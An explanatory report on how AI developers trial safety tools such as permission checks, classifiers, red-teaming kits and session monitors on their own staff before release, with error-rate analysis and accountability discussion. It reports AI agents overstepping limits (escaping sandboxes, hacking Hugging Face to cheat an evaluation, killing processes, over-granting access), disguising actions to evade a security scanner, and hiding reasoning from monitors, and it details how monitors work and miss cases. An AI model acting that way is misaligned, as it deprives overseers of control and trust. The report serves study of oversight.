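# How AI developers use safety tools internally before releasing them to customers and reporting to regulators

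## What does it mean to use a safety tool internally first?

Companies that develop large AI models also build tools to prevent harm by those models and the people who use them. They use many of these tools internally first, on employees' projects or behind their own products. They release some to customers months later and never release others. Governments have begun to ask developers how they use AI internally, which is separate from what they sell.

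OpenAI used Auto-review, a feature of its coding agent Codex, internally first in the spring of 2026. Codex writes and runs software, normally inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit one part of the disk and run local commands. Other actions, such as connecting to the network, need the user's approval. With Auto-review, a second AI agent decides instead. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI prepared the feature. OpenAI compared the reviewer's decisions with employees' approvals in a sample of Codex sessions from March, and the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests. OpenAI also tested it on artificial dangerous cases, because ordinary work at the company contains too few real ones. It then switched Auto-review on for staff and released it to users in late April. By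 that time, most of the Codex desktop app's use within OpenAI, measured by the amount of text processed, was in Auto-review mode.

In an illustrative snapshot from the company, 9,280 of 10,000 Codex actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

### The main kinds of safety tool

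A safety tool is software or a model that detects, blocks, tests for or records harmful behaviour by an AI system or its users. Auto-review, for example, is a permission check on an agent. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar check called auto mode.

Content classifiers have been around for longer. A classifier is a model that sorts content or actions into categories such as allowed and blocked. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional way to make one, in which people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a written policy and the model infers the boundary from the labels without being given the policy.

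Other tools look for faults but block nothing. Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses, and Microsoft's toolkit PyRIT automates the tedious part. It sends a hostile prompt, scores the reply, and uses the score to write the next prompt, repeating this until it reaches the tester's goal. In one exercise on a Copilot system, Microsoft (2024) generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the answers in hours instead of weeks. Anthropic's Petri is a related tool for auditing models. One model plays out scenarios for the model under test, and another scores the transcripts for tendencies such as deception.

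Misuse detection relies on records of past activity. When security software at OpenAI raises an alert about Codex, an AI triage agent reads the logs, including the original request and the approval decisions. OpenAI says the agent's analysis helps the security team tell expected behaviour and honest mistakes from activity that needs escalation.

Vulnerability scanners fit the definition less neatly, because the flaws they find may come from human programmers and may do no harm until an attacker exploits them. But coding agents now write much of the software that needs checking, and developers have released scanners to customers in much the same way as other safety tools. OpenAI's scanner Aardvark starts with a threat model, which describes what the software has to protect. It checks each code change against that model, tries to trigger any suspected flaw in an isolated environment, and proposes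 a fix for a person to review.

### Using a model internally and using a safety tool internally

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model for real work inside the company that developed it, such as writing the company's code or generating training data. Definitions differ on whether customers can also have access to the model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reserves the term for systems available only within the developing organisation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) applies it to models that do "privileged tasks", such as AI research or maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not customers can use them too.

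The wider definition copes better with systems that move from one side to the other. A company's exclusive use of a system can be temporary or permanent, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out. If exclusivity were essential, an agent working on a company's training code would stop being internally deployed on the day customers got access to it, though its work and its permissions had not changed. (Legal usage is broader again: according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), several legal frameworks count a company's own use of a system as deployment.)

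Using a safety tool internally means checking the work that a model does inside the company, whereas internal deployment means using the model to do that work. A company can do a lot of one and little of the other. Kwon and Casper report that frontier developers often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for research. Even if a developer runs a permission check on its staff's coding agents, it may not have any check on its research models. Internal tool use and internal deployment overlap when the safety tool is itself a model, as Auto-review is.

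### Four things that "internal use" can mean

Developers use the phrase loosely, and the evidence behind it varies a good deal.

Using a safety tool internally first may mean only that the company built it in response to its own problems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* takes examples of what the tool should block from the company's internal log of agents' misbehaviour. In one logged case, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. Microsoft's PyRIT similarly started in 2022 as one-off scripts, and the company's red team added features as it found them useful. Customers can learn from such a history which problems the makers had in mind, but it includes no measurements of how well the tool works.

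A developer can measure a safety tool's behavior by replaying staff logs through it and counting what it would have blocked. The tool's mistakes don't disrupt anyone's work, and engineers can run several versions on the same logs. The weak point is the set of human decisions used to judge the tool. OpenAI compared Auto-review with what employees had approved, yet Trębacz and colleagues give careless human approval as one reason for building the tool, since people click through commands they do not fully understand. Some of the requests employees approved may have been ones that should have been stopped.

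Staff use means running the tool live on the work of the developer's own employees and their AI agents. Its mistakes now slow real work, and the developer can observe how people and agents respond to its decisions. OpenAI learned from live use that Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of Auto-review's refusals, which it could not have learned by replaying old logs. Live use can also uncover real vulnerabilities. OpenAI reports that in early internal runs its scanner found a critical authentication flaw that crossed the boundary between customers' accounts, along with many other issues, and that its security team patched them within hours. Such findings are good evidence that a scanner can catch serious flaws, but they don't show how many it missed.

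In-house product use means running a tool behind the developer's public products without offering the tool itself to anyone else. It is internal only in the sense that the developer controls the tool. OpenAI used its content classifier Safety Reasoner this way in products such as the video generator Sora 2. The tool has to handle material from the public, including attackers, so this tests it much more harshly than staff use does.

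Auditing tools don't fit neatly into any of these categories. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Employees run the tool on a model being prepared for public release, not on their own work. The closest match is probably in-house product use, except that the audit takes place before launch.

### The usual stages, and how tools depart from them

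A tool typically starts in research, then goes to staff, then to a few early customers, and then becomes generally available. In some cases, it later becomes the default setting. External release means making the tool available to customers or the public in any form, whether as a feature, a paid or free service, or a download.

Aardvark followed this order fairly closely. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* describes running the tool continuously for several months on the company's own code and, at the same time, on the code of a few outside partners, so two stages overlapped. The private beta opened in October 2025, according to The Hacker News (2026). In March 2026 the tool became Codex Security, a research preview for paying customers. In July OpenAI published the code of the scanner's command-line program but kept access to the scanner restricted, according to Constantin's *OpenAI open-sources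 Codex Security, but gates the scanner* (2026). That autumn, newer OpenAI security tools were at early stages of the sequence. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) lists an automated penetration tester in early access and a patching tool in preview.

The last stage, making the tool the default, matters because many users never change a setting. Claude Code's permission check is now the default on several paid plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

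Testing tools often follow a different path. According to Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had Petri before its release. Anthropic released the toolbox directly to the public as open-source software in October 2025 and later handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. Microsoft released PyRIT for free in February 2024 and only later built it into a commercial service. *Introducing AI Red Teaming Agent* (2025) announced the service's public preview in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The stage a tool has reached indicates who can use it but not how well it works, which has to be calculated separately.

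### Error rates and base rates

A tool that separates harmful items from harmless ones can make two kinds of error. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly blocks or flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through. Stricter settings usually let through fewer harmful items but block or flag more harmless ones. The consequences of these errors also depend on the base rate, which is the share of examined items that are harmful. The base rate depends on where the tool is used, so it can change completely when the tool is moved to a new setting.

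Suppose a permission check has a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 10%, and it examines 100,000 actions by a developer's staff and 100,000 by customers. These figures are invented.

| | Staff | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of harmful actions | 0.1% | 2% |
| Harmful actions | 100 | 2,000 |
| Harmful actions blocked | 90 | 1,800 |
| Harmful actions missed | 10 | 200 |
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked | 999 | 980 |
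| Share of blocks that were right | 8% | 65% |

The tool is identical in both columns. Employees would find it a nuisance because it would make about eleven mistaken blocks for every correct one. Most of the blocks customers saw would be correct, but twenty times as many harmful actions would get past the tool. In general, the share of blocks that are correct is *b*(1 − *n*) / [*b*(1 − *n*) + (1 − *b*)*p*], where *b* is the base rate, *p* is the false positive rate and *n* is the false negative rate. Engineers call this share precision, and they call the share of harmful actions caught, 1 − *n*, recall.

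Developers have to choose between a tool that catches more problems and one that is faster and raises fewer false alarms. OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in the AI reviewer that checks every proposed code change at the company, reasoning that people bypass a slow or noisy safeguard.

Published figures need reading with the same care. OpenAI announced that false positive rates "on detections" had fallen by more than 50% during Codex Security's beta. That wording suggests the share of reported flaws that turned out not to be real, a number that moves with the base rate, and the announcement gives no starting level. The results for Auto-review are fuller, but they come from different kinds of data. If every request that employees approved was harmless, the 99.1% approval rate implies a false positive rate of about 0.9%. The reviewer also refused 90.3% of the artificial cases in which an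 agent overstepped its instructions, which implies a false negative rate of 9.7%. Those cases were synthetic, so they reveal nothing about how often agents overstep in real work, and nobody could calculate from these numbers how many of the seven refusals in the snapshot were correct. (A reviewer that approved everything would have scored 100% on the staff logs. Trębacz and colleagues rightly file that result under usability, not safety.)

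The refusal rate also depends on which cases are tested. Auto-review refused 99.3% of attacks in three categories of prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The rate drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. The developers say most of the missed cases were not serious enough to block.

### Internal control and external accountability

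When OpenAI runs Auto-review on its own staff, it is using an internal control, which is a rule, tool or review that a company applies to itself and can change by itself. The term comes from auditing. Graduate School USA's *Legislation, Standards, and Guidance for Auditors* reproduces the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) definition of internal control as a process that provides "reasonable assurance" that an organisation will achieve its objectives. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) names honest reporting and compliance with the law as possible objectives. But management is responsible for the control. OpenAI picks the model that reviews its agents' requests and writes the policy, and it can loosen either at any time.

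External accountability is an actor's duty to explain and justify its conduct to an outside forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition follows Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a study of European government. For Bovens, the possibility of consequences separates being held to account from merely providing information. He adds that transparency is not enough on its own, because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum.

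Releasing a tool meets very little of this. Auto-review is open source, so a regulator could download and test it. Those tests would show how the software behaves on the regulator's cases, but not how often OpenAI's employees override the reviewer, what harm got past it, or how much of the company's work runs in the mode that skips approval. OpenAI can keep those records private unless someone has the power to demand them. It has volunteered a fair amount, including the admission that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands it should have stopped. That disclosure is useful and candid, but in Bovens' terms it is transparency rather than accountability, because readers of a blog post cannot compel OpenAI to answer further questions.

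Customers are arguably a kind of forum. They can complain, ask for evidence before they sign, or take their money elsewhere, and Bovens allows for informal consequences. But they can observe only how the tool performs on their own work. A bank that buys a permission check learns whether it suits the bank. The bank has no particular reason to ask how the check performs on the agents that help build the developer's next model, and no right to an answer.

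A developer can also be accountable for its safety tools without releasing them. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose which safeguards cover their internally deployed models and whether anyone has tried to make a model fool its monitors. A company could disclose both in full for tools that it never releases to customers. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models, already requires developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Selling the tools that reduce this risk does not meet that requirement.

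## Why do developers start with their own staff and systems?

The best reason for developers to use safety tools internally first is the risk from their own use of new models. Employees usually get a new model before anyone else, so if it behaves badly, it will probably do so first in their work. A tool meant to catch the problem has to be running there.

Developers also start internally because they have fuller logs of their own agents' work than of their customers', and they can ask a colleague what an instruction meant. They can undo many mistakes and suspend access without cutting off a paying customer. Not publicizing a tool may also keep attackers from targeting it for a while. In 2026, OpenAI published several accounts of its own internal failures, which support some of these reasons much better than others.

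### The strongest models reach staff first

*AI Behind Closed Doors* notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. In late 2026, staff at AI developers still had access to models before the public did. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, which summarizes Axios reporting, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. An unreleased OpenAI model helped prove results for hundreds of other problems.

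The case for protecting this early use goes back at least to January 2025, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Developers' safety policies at the time centred on testing a model before its public release. METR argued that this suits cars, toys and medical devices, which mainly endanger the customer, but comes too late to prevent the harm a powerful AI model can do to the public while only its developer has it. Employees could misuse the model, or thieves could steal its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The model itself, working as an agent, could pursue goals nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to computers outside the company.

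METR wanted developers to keep those tests, but also to check for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, at a minimum, and to monitor that use. Events have since supported part of the argument. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation, as IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI* reports. OpenAI's accounts from that year describe agents overstepping their instructions, so they don't show whether METR was right to worry about theft and rogue employees.

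OpenAI set its priorities in a similar way. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company says it had concentrated its monitoring on staff use of its most advanced models and on those models' reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which models earn rewards for succeeding at tasks. It considered these the riskiest settings because they could combine capable models with tools, sensitive systems and network access.

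### What staff use revealed about a long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the best-documented case. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI had built it to work alone for very long periods, and gave it to staff for limited, monitored use.

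The model then did things that OpenAI's evaluations had not caught. In one internal test, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a real improvement. OpenAI had told it to report the result only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the model followed the contest's rules, which called for a public submission. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, where earlier models had given up, and then published the result.

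In another case, the model searched for other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, so it disguised the next one and wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing so to get past the scanner.

OpenAI had designed its evaluations for models that work for shorter periods, and a persistent model has more chances to go wrong. Many safety controls also judge one action at a time, but over hours or days an agent can take a series of steps that each look acceptable and lead to a result no one would have approved.

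OpenAI paused staff access to the model and turned the failures into new evaluations. It found that its models became worse at retaining instructions during long sessions, so it trained the model to retain them. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions. If the model appears to be bypassing a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

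To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved and ran the model again. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards and was still tuning them to interrupt people less often.

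This is good evidence that staff use can expose failures that evaluations miss, but the evidence that the repair worked is weaker. OpenAI gives no detection rate, and it tested the safeguards on the kinds of failure that had prompted it to build them. The recreated environments were imperfect, and the company acknowledges that a model does not always repeat its misbehaviour in a replay. The "low severity" label is also questionable. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill. No safeguard stopped the command, which happened to time out before it ran.

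OpenAI detected no new circumvention in the weeks after access resumed, which is more encouraging because the evidence comes from real work. But it was relying largely on its monitoring to notice any, and the result would have looked the same if the monitoring had missed one.

### Logs and intentions

Replays like these need detailed records. A developer can keep such records of its own agents and rebuild the systems they were working in. It has less information from customers, some of whom buy zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep prompts and responses after processing them.

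Even so, internal logs can have gaps. OpenAI admitted in August 2026 that its monitoring had not covered every training run and every use of a model with tools. It has since built a larger system, in which detectors that need little computing power inspect a model's internal activity at each token (roughly a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which use more computing power and examine the full sequence of actions. OpenAI estimated that the system uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. A developer can decide to commit that much computing power to monitoring its own systems before it knows whether any customer would do the same.

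Records also have to stay intact. In guidelines published in September, OpenAI recommended storing transcripts of agents' work so that nobody can alter them, even by accident, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Even a complete, unaltered log can mislead. The long-running model's behaviour was easy to recognise because the model described what it was doing, but other models may not do this. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources for Axios. According to IBTimes UK, some of them described internal models that hid how they reached their answers or gave explanations meant to satisfy human monitors. The sources are anonymous, and nobody outside the companies can measure how common this is. If the sources are right, developers will need evidence beyond the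 model's own account of its reasoning.

Employees can help a developer judge whether an agent's action was a mistake, because they know what they asked for. When an agent misreads an instruction and deletes part of a shared code repository, as in Anthropic's incident log for Claude Code, the log records the instruction and the deletion, and the employee who gave the instruction can say whether they wanted the deletion. OpenAI's session monitor uses this knowledge by asking the user to review each alarm.

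The user is a biased judge, though, because he or she wants the work finished and letting the agent continue is the quickest way to do that. OpenAI's August procedure for serious alarms is stricter. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue seems better where a mistake could do serious damage.

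### Undoing mistakes and pausing access

Developers can often repair damage to their own systems. They can restore deleted files, cancel a faulty code change or apologise to a colleague. These remedies work only while the damage stays inside the company. The long-running model's contest entry became public, and although OpenAI closed the submission quickly, other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced during another organisation's evaluation. The entry disclosed only a useful training technique, but closing the submission would not have contained personal data or a company secret either.

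Pausing has a better record. OpenAI suspended access to the long-running model. In the summer, it also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, after the Hugging Face attack and early signs that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. When OpenAI announced the halt in August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

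The autumn pause was broader. On September 20, a research model in training got limited internet access through a gap in its network isolation. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, its November account. An Associated Press report of September 27, KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, instead places the decision on Friday, September 25, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted beyond their instructions on federal government websites. If the dates OpenAI gave in November are right, the pause had lasted five days before the public heard of it.

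A company also needs a reliable way to stop its models. The September kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI now has a central system called Control Room, which The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes. Each research job has an identifier, and the software that runs the model must get permission from Control Room before producing output. Once someone stops a job, Control Room refuses permission. Stopping takes up to 35 seconds because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room breaks down, all requests to the models fail until it recovers. That is sensible for research, where an interruption delays work, but a hospital or a bank might not accept it.

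Pausing a model is less disruptive when only the developer's staff use it, because no customer loses a service. Even so, OpenAI reported that a pause caused great expense and delayed its research. As METR points out, a developer can also withdraw a model from its public service, and only open weights, which anyone can download and run, cannot be recalled. A pause does not remove the risk of theft, since METR observes that a trained model remains worth stealing even when nobody is using it.

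### A review before staff get the model

Until recently, OpenAI's rules were less strict about staff use than about release. The 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* barred the company from deploying a model with "High" capabilities in a dangerous field until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. The framework required safeguards during development, regardless of release plans, only if a model reached the more extreme "Critical" level.

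OpenAI's November 2026 policy divides a model's life cycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. It also introduces safety cases, which aviation and nuclear power already rely on. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Models can reach far more systems in staff use than in research. During research, OpenAI keeps its most advanced models in sandboxes without live internet access. Employees who later use a model can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the policy. Isolation then protects much less, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own good behaviour, safeguards in the surrounding systems and live monitoring. It monitors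 every internal deployment in which a model uses tools, watching in particular for models that bypass security limits or send sensitive data where it should not go.

This comes close to what METR had asked for almost two years earlier. How much it will achieve depends on how demanding the reviews are, and they are only an internal control. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those in aviation, since each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. Its guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. The extension to staff use and release came just two months later, when the difficulty OpenAI had described had hardly gone away.

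### Secrecy, and systems that stay inside

Secrecy is the reason for starting internally that has the least evidence behind it. METR concedes in a footnote that hiding a model's existence or abilities provides some "security through obscurity". The same reasoning plausibly extends to safety tools, since outsiders cannot practise attacks on a filter they cannot access. OpenAI's accounts include no attack that secrecy prevented, though such a success would be hard to observe.

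Secrecy also doesn't help much when the adversary is already inside the developer's systems. The long-running model tried something, saw the scanner block it and tried something else. It didn't need a published description of the scanner to do this.

METR accepts some delay in disclosure, which it compares to the way security researchers may hold back news of a software flaw. But it objects to developers building powerful models in secret and announcing them only on release, because the public then bears a risk without knowing about or agreeing to it.

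*AI Behind Closed Doors*, by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes two commercial reasons companies may have for keeping a model in-house much longer. A model that can do the work of AI researchers might be worth more inside the company than on the market, particularly if it let hundreds of researchers do the work of tens of millions. And if the first company to build a vastly superior system takes most of the profits, a company that sold access to its best model would be helping its rivals catch up.

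Apollo acknowledges that it had little public evidence, and its examples mostly show delayed releases. OpenAI eventually sold GPT-4. It finished Voice Engine, which generates speech, in late 2022 and kept it from the public until early 2024, a delay Apollo attributes to caution. Meta used a tool for writing software tests only on its own platforms, but that tool is far less capable than an artificial researcher. The clearest example is Safe Superintelligence's stated plan to make a safe superintelligence its only product, which implies that it will keep everything it builds before then internal. Whether other companies do the same depends on whether research gains come to outweigh the sales that help pay for the research.

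By late 2026, some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future models for internal use because they were too dangerous to release, according to Daily Sabah. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is also METR's argument.

If developers never release their strongest models, they may never release the safety tools built to restrain them either. Internal use would then no longer be a step toward customer release, and outsiders would lose even the limited view that a release gives them.

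### Weaker safeguards inside, and fewer attackers

Employees often use models under different conditions from customers, which makes internal use a less useful rehearsal for release. In an analysis it calls speculative, *AI Behind Closed Doors* suggests that a company has a reason to loosen safeguards for its own researchers, because safeguards can make a model less capable and the company's reputation depends more on what customers see. Internal agents may also have permissions that no customer's agent would get, such as the ability to change the code that trains or oversees their successors.

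In October 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that research settings differ from those in which customers use its models, and that models in development may not have finished safety training. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, safeguards had been deliberately lowered when the test escapes happened that summer.

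These differences make internal failures an uncertain guide to what customers will experience. A half-trained model with its safeguards lowered may misbehave more than the released version. That is useful to developers who want examples of misbehaviour, and it makes the model a hard test for a safety tool. But the released model may also fail in different ways, so developers have to check separately whether the tool's internal results carry over to customers.

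Staff use is a limited test of tools against public misuse because employees seldom try to run scams or obtain instructions for weapons. The few who pretend to do so to test a filter cannot think of everything that millions of strangers will try. METR emphasizes internal danger but agrees that testing before release matters for these harms. The real test of a misuse classifier is therefore its use behind a public product, which is where OpenAI put Safety Reasoner.

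By contrast, much of the danger that permission checks and session monitors guard against comes from the agent itself. An agent that deletes the wrong files for an employee may well do the same for a customer, so developers can reasonably start with staff use.

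## How did Claude Code's permission check move from staff data to a customer default?

Claude Code's auto mode guards against this kind of mistake. It went from Anthropic's staff to most of its customers in less than a year. Staff began using it in January 2026, some customers got a preview in March, and Anthropic made it the default on several plans in August. The company published test results for both the preview and the new default. The earlier results are based largely on employees' work, while the later ones mostly compare auto mode with people who approve commands by hand.

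### From an incident log to live use by staff

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic, users approved 93% of these requests. Users who were tired of the prompts could either run the agent in a sandbox, which is safe but needs new configuration for each capability, or use a setting with "dangerously" in its name to turn off every check.

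The deleted branches were one of several cases in Anthropic's incident log. Agents had also uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to alter a live database. One agent hit a login error and began searching for other credentials. Another, told to "cancel my job", picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. None of these cases involved an attacker. Anthropic calls the behaviour "overeager", meaning that the agent tries to help but goes further than the user would approve.

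Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: overeagerness, an honest mistake about how much an action will affect, prompt injection, and a misaligned model with goals of its own. It tuned auto mode for overeagerness and honest mistakes, because its internal testing had produced real examples of both. It had not seen misaligned goals in practice.

Anthropic's engineering article describes tests on recorded actions, but the tool also ran live on staff work before its release. Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told the software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that Anthropic had used it internally since January. It launched publicly on 24 March, so staff had it for seven to twelve weeks first. Wu said that by July almost everyone at the company used it, but she did not say how many people had it in January.

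The Claude Code team normally gives new features to employees first and releases the ones that enough of them keep using. That is a sensible test of whether people like a feature, but a permission check that blocked almost nothing might easily pass it. Wu said that Anthropic's alignment and safeguards teams also worked on the internal rollout and built evaluations. Neither she nor the engineering article reports how many live actions auto mode blocked in those weeks, or how many of those blocks were mistakes.

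In August Anthropic described three actions that auto mode had stopped inside the company, but did not say when they happened. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. When an employee asked for read-only access to billing, Claude chose a role with full administrative control. These are convincing examples of damage that a check can prevent, but they don't include anything the tool missed.

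### How auto mode decides

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file or searching code. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can inspect them later through version control, which records every change. Finally, it allows actions the user has approved in advance with a narrow rule, but it suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any shell command, because they would exempt the most dangerous actions from review.

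Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. At launch this was Claude Sonnet 4.6, working in two stages:

1. A fast filter answers yes or no with a single token. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking. If it finds no problem, the action goes ahead.
2. If the filter objects, the same model reads the same material again with a different final instruction, which asks it to reason carefully before deciding. This costs more, but it happens only for the minority of actions that the filter has flagged.

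The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the results of earlier actions because they may contain an attacker's instructions. A separate probe scans incoming results and warns the agent about suspicious content.

Because the classifier doesn't see the agent's messages or the results of its actions, it lacks some useful context. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. Anthropic tested alternatives before it settled on this design. Adding the agent's messages and the results lowered performance on its test cases of overeager behavior. A version that received only the actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it blocked things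 that users had plainly requested.

Work that Claude Code delegates to another agent needs extra checks. Inside the second agent's session, Claude Code's instruction looks like an order from the user, so everything seems authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task before Claude Code hands it over, and reviews the second agent's actions again when that agent reports back.

More than twenty default rules describe actions to block, such as destroying or leaking data, disabling security logs, and skipping review on shared systems. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, some are hard rules that no user instruction can override. The user can override the others, but only with a specific request. For example, asking Claude to force-push a named branch authorises it to overwrite the project's shared history on that branch, but asking it to "clean up the repo" does not.

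By default, the classifier trusts only the current project and the remote repositories already connected to it. A company has to list its other repositories, storage and internal domains, or auto mode will treat them as places where data might leak. Anthropic says pushes to a company's own repositories are among the actions most often blocked by mistake, and advises new customers to list those repositories first.

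When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block. A mistaken block therefore usually leads to one retry instead of ending the session. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

At launch, Claude Code ended a run that reached either limit if there was no user to ask. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, such a run now continues, although the action stays blocked. This is convenient for overnight work, but it weakens the limit in runs that nobody is watching. Anthropic had described the limit as a backstop against an agent that keeps pushing toward something the user would not want.

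### The tests on staff data

Anthropic measured auto mode's false positives on 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' Claude Code sessions. It measured false negatives on 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Staff actions wrongly blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic leaks missed (of 1,000) |
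|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode tolerable to use by cutting the number of ordinary actions blocked from about 850 of the 10,000 to about 40. But it also more than doubled the share of overeager actions that got through, because it released roughly five of the 52 that the fast filter had correctly stopped. The commentator Zvi observed in *Claude Code, Codex and Agentic Coding #7* that Anthropic could clearly have chosen a different balance.

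In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might have asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change without mentioning a force-push. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

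The 17% figure is also imprecise, because 52 is a small number. Anthropic does not give the count of misses, but nine is the only whole number out of 52 that rounds to 17%. (The fast filter's 6.6% does not match any whole number, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs, and nine would then be approximate.) A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

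Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of cases, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 9/52 and *n* = 52, the formula becomes (0.210 ± 0.109)/1.074, or 9.4% to 29.7%. The results are therefore compatible with the tool missing anywhere from one in eleven overeager actions to nearly one in three. The same calculation for the synthetic leaks, with 57 misses in 1,000, gives a much narrower range of 4.4% to 7.3%.

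The interval allows only for chance, and there are two other reasons to think 17% is optimistic. Somebody had noticed all 52 of these actions, and actions that nobody noticed may well be harder for a classifier to catch too. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the fast filter and to decide what the classifier should receive, so they were not a fresh test of the finished design.

Anthropic called 17% "the honest number" and wrote that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviewed each action carefully.

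### An outside test with ambiguous requests

In April, researchers at two universities published a much harsher test in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 128 requests whose general aim was clear but whose limits were often vague, such as asking the agent to deal with some old jobs in a queue that also held other people's. They then checked each of the 253 changes Claude tried to make against a list of what the request allowed. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unauthorised changes (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

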